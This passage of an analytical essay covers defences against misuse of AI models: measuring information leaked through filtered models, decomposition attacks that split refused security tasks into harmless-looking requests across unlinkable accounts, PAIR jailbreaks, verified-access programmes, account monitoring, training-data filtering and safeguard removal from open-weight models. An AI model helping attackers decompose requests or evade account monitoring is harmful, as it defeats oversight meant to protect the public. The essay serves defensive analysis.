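Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tried to measure it. They had a small attacking model answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, before and after it consulted a larger model guarded by filters. If the attacking model gives the correct answer a probability of *p* beforehand and *q* afterwards, the leaked information is

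*q* log(*q*/*p*).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but after the second the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

They compared harmless-looking questions with PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method.

| Attacking model | Method | Leak, biology | Leak, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
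|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Harmless-looking questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Harmless-looking questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The harmless-looking questions drew out more information and set off the filters less often, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could be due to chance. Choosing the right answer from a short list is much easier than making a weapon, so these scores don't show how much an attacker could accomplish.

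In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models on a set of 12 complete tasks. gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, solved none on its own. When it could pass disguised parts of each task to the stronger GPT-5.2 and adjust its plan as it went, it solved 64%. GPT-5.2 solved 44% when it received the tasks directly.

Glukhov and colleagues also ask what it would take to limit the total leak. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, they prove that *k* answers from separate conversations leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. A developer could meet the limit for a single answer by replying with probability

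*t* = ε / *L*,

where *L* is the most that any answer could leak, and otherwise returning nothing. Suppose the developer will tolerate a total leak of 0.5 over 100 questions, the worst answer leaks 0.25, and the extra term is zero. Then ε is 0.005 and *t* is 2%, so honest users get no reply to 98% of their questions.

Nobody could sell that product, and no developer knows *L* for every possible attacker and question. But the formula suggests a better approach than making every answer less useful. A developer can limit *k*, the number of related answers one person collects, or allow a larger ε for people it has reason to trust.

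### Verified access for professionals

Anthropic blocks penetration testing on Fable 5 until it can limit access to legitimate users. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one way to do this. Anthropic's generally available models block most security work, but since October, professionals who pass its checks have been able to use its strongest models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocking classifiers.

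The programme has three tiers. Applicants provide details of their organisation and identity, describe their security work, and attest that they meet their tier's security controls. Anthropic currently admits independent researchers and bug bounty hunters only to the Defense Access tier. According to Anthropic, participants must generally let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. They may use the programme only for internal work unless they apply separately.

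OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that it had gained Blue and Red tiers for defensive work. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes. OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope a researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first. For biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access to the GPT-Rosalind model for vetted developers and US government partners.

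Governments can also decide who gets access. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default. The restriction was much blunter than Anthropic's tiers, because customers without approval couldn't use the model even for harmless work.

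These programmes use information that no classifier could find in the text of a request. But a person's job is only a rough guide to what they intend. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases from September in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. A credential check might have approved some of these scientists, so there is good reason to keep monitoring people after they pass. A company could test its checks by having outsiders apply with false credentials and counting how many are approved.

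### Watching accounts instead of answers

Anthropic blocked the scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Blocking users lets a company respond to a pattern of requests even if no single answer would be unacceptable on its own. Gounder notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal safeguards cover such use.

Monitoring accounts works only if the company can tell which accounts belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who split a task into parts and request them from accounts the company can't connect. They built 91 computer security tasks that models refuse when asked directly, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

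None of the eight practical defences tested stopped the attacks within those limits. On types of task the defences hadn't seen, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two. Understanding the requests better wouldn't have solved the problem. An idealised defence that knew exactly what each request provided, and kept one record across all accounts, had to block 22% to 25% of the harmless requests to stop every attack. Another that also knew which accounts shared their answers stopped every attack without blocking any harmless requests.

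Sun and colleagues had to construct the harmless requests, and they have no data on how often real attackers behave this way. Brown and colleagues favour grouping suspicious activity across accounts, and Sun and colleagues accept that such monitoring works when the company can see all the requests whose answers the attacker combines. Its success in practice therefore depends partly on how hard it is to open accounts that nobody can link.

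The same is true of rate limits. If each account can ask 20 sensitive questions a day, an attacker with 50 accounts can ask 1,000. Requiring a verified identity and a payment for each account makes it much harder to open 50. Sun and colleagues include identity checks, payment and rate limits among the possible remedies, but note that these have drawbacks. Someone with an embarrassing medical question may reasonably not want to prove their identity before asking it.

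### Removing knowledge and withholding tools

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data. A model that never learned how to purify a nerve agent can't repeat the instructions, no matter who asks or how they word the request. This is roughly least privilege applied to knowledge, and it doesn't depend on recognising a jailbreak.

The model still needs to learn ordinary chemistry, and a capable model might work out some of the missing steps, just as an attacker can combine separate pieces of information. It could also find them through a search tool or in a document the user pastes in. Filtering affects every user, so a scientist developing an antidote loses the same help as an attacker, and a company that wants to serve that scientist needs a separate model. Filtering is most promising for specialised knowledge that few honest users need. It is much less useful in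 computer security, where finding a flaw and fixing it require similar knowledge.

Withholding tools helps when the user wants the model to act as well as explain. An agent with no internet access can describe a flaw in a server but can't attack the server. The user can copy code the agent writes and run it elsewhere, so withholding tools mainly stops people who lack the skill to do that. It does little when the user only wants harmful written instructions.

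A person with a recipe for a biological weapon still has to make the weapon, though. Gounder connects the September cases to gaps in the screening of DNA orders. Amer and colleagues point out that when the violation is something the recipient does later, a monitor that observes that action can check it instead of the text. A DNA supplier, for example, can compare an order with known dangerous sequences without knowing what a chatbot told the customer. Such a check can also make mistakes, but it gives the security framing an action to limit outside the AI company's product.

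### Open-weight models

All these controls, except removing training data and screening DNA orders, depend on a company running the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. An attacker can switch off the classifiers, rewrite the system prompt and retrain the model to stop refusing. The company has no account to ban, and the attacker can connect any tools to the model.

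Both framings fail here because the attacker owns the computer the safeguards run on. The attacker controls the content filter and can tamper with the reference monitor, which has to be tamper-proof. The developer can't withdraw the model either. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026, but nobody can shut off copies already on people's computers.

This problem is specific to jailbreaks and other misuse by whoever runs the model. A company that uses an open-weight model to read its employees' email can still protect it with CaMeL or a classifier. The attacker is a stranger who sends an email, and the company wants the protection to work.

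Open-weight models also make guarded models easier to misuse. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, and by Glukhov, Han and colleagues, an open-weight model planned the questions and a stronger model answered them. The company running the stronger model could refuse individual questions, but it had no control over the model that combined the answers.

### A classifier as an access control

A defender of the security framing can reply that a classifier that decides who may receive which answer is itself an access control. Glukhov and colleagues sketch a traditional access control system, in which each user has a clearance and each file or tool has a security level. It mainly stops untrusted users from misusing tools, but they say developers could adapt it to keep information confidential. A verified toxicologist might then receive answers that a member of the public could not.

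Somebody can set a file's level in advance, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a classifier has to read each answer and decide its level. (Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that chooses only from pre-approved templates, but it would be far less useful than a chatbot.) On a hosted service, the classifier can check every answer and users can't tamper with it, so it meets two of Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor. It fails the third because nobody can verify that its judgements are always correct.

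The result is a probabilistic access control. Let *v* be the chance that a malicious applicant gets approved, and *m* the chance that an attacker without approval gets past the classifier. If approved users receive the answer freely, the attacker's chance of getting it is

*v* + (1 − *v*)*m*.

If *v* is 1% and *m* is 20%, the attacker succeeds about 21% of the time. Reducing *m* to 1% lowers this to about 2%, and after that the company would gain more from improving its checks on applicants. But if a persistent attacker can push *m* close to 100%, even perfect checks achieve almost nothing, because anyone who fails them can use a jailbreak instead.
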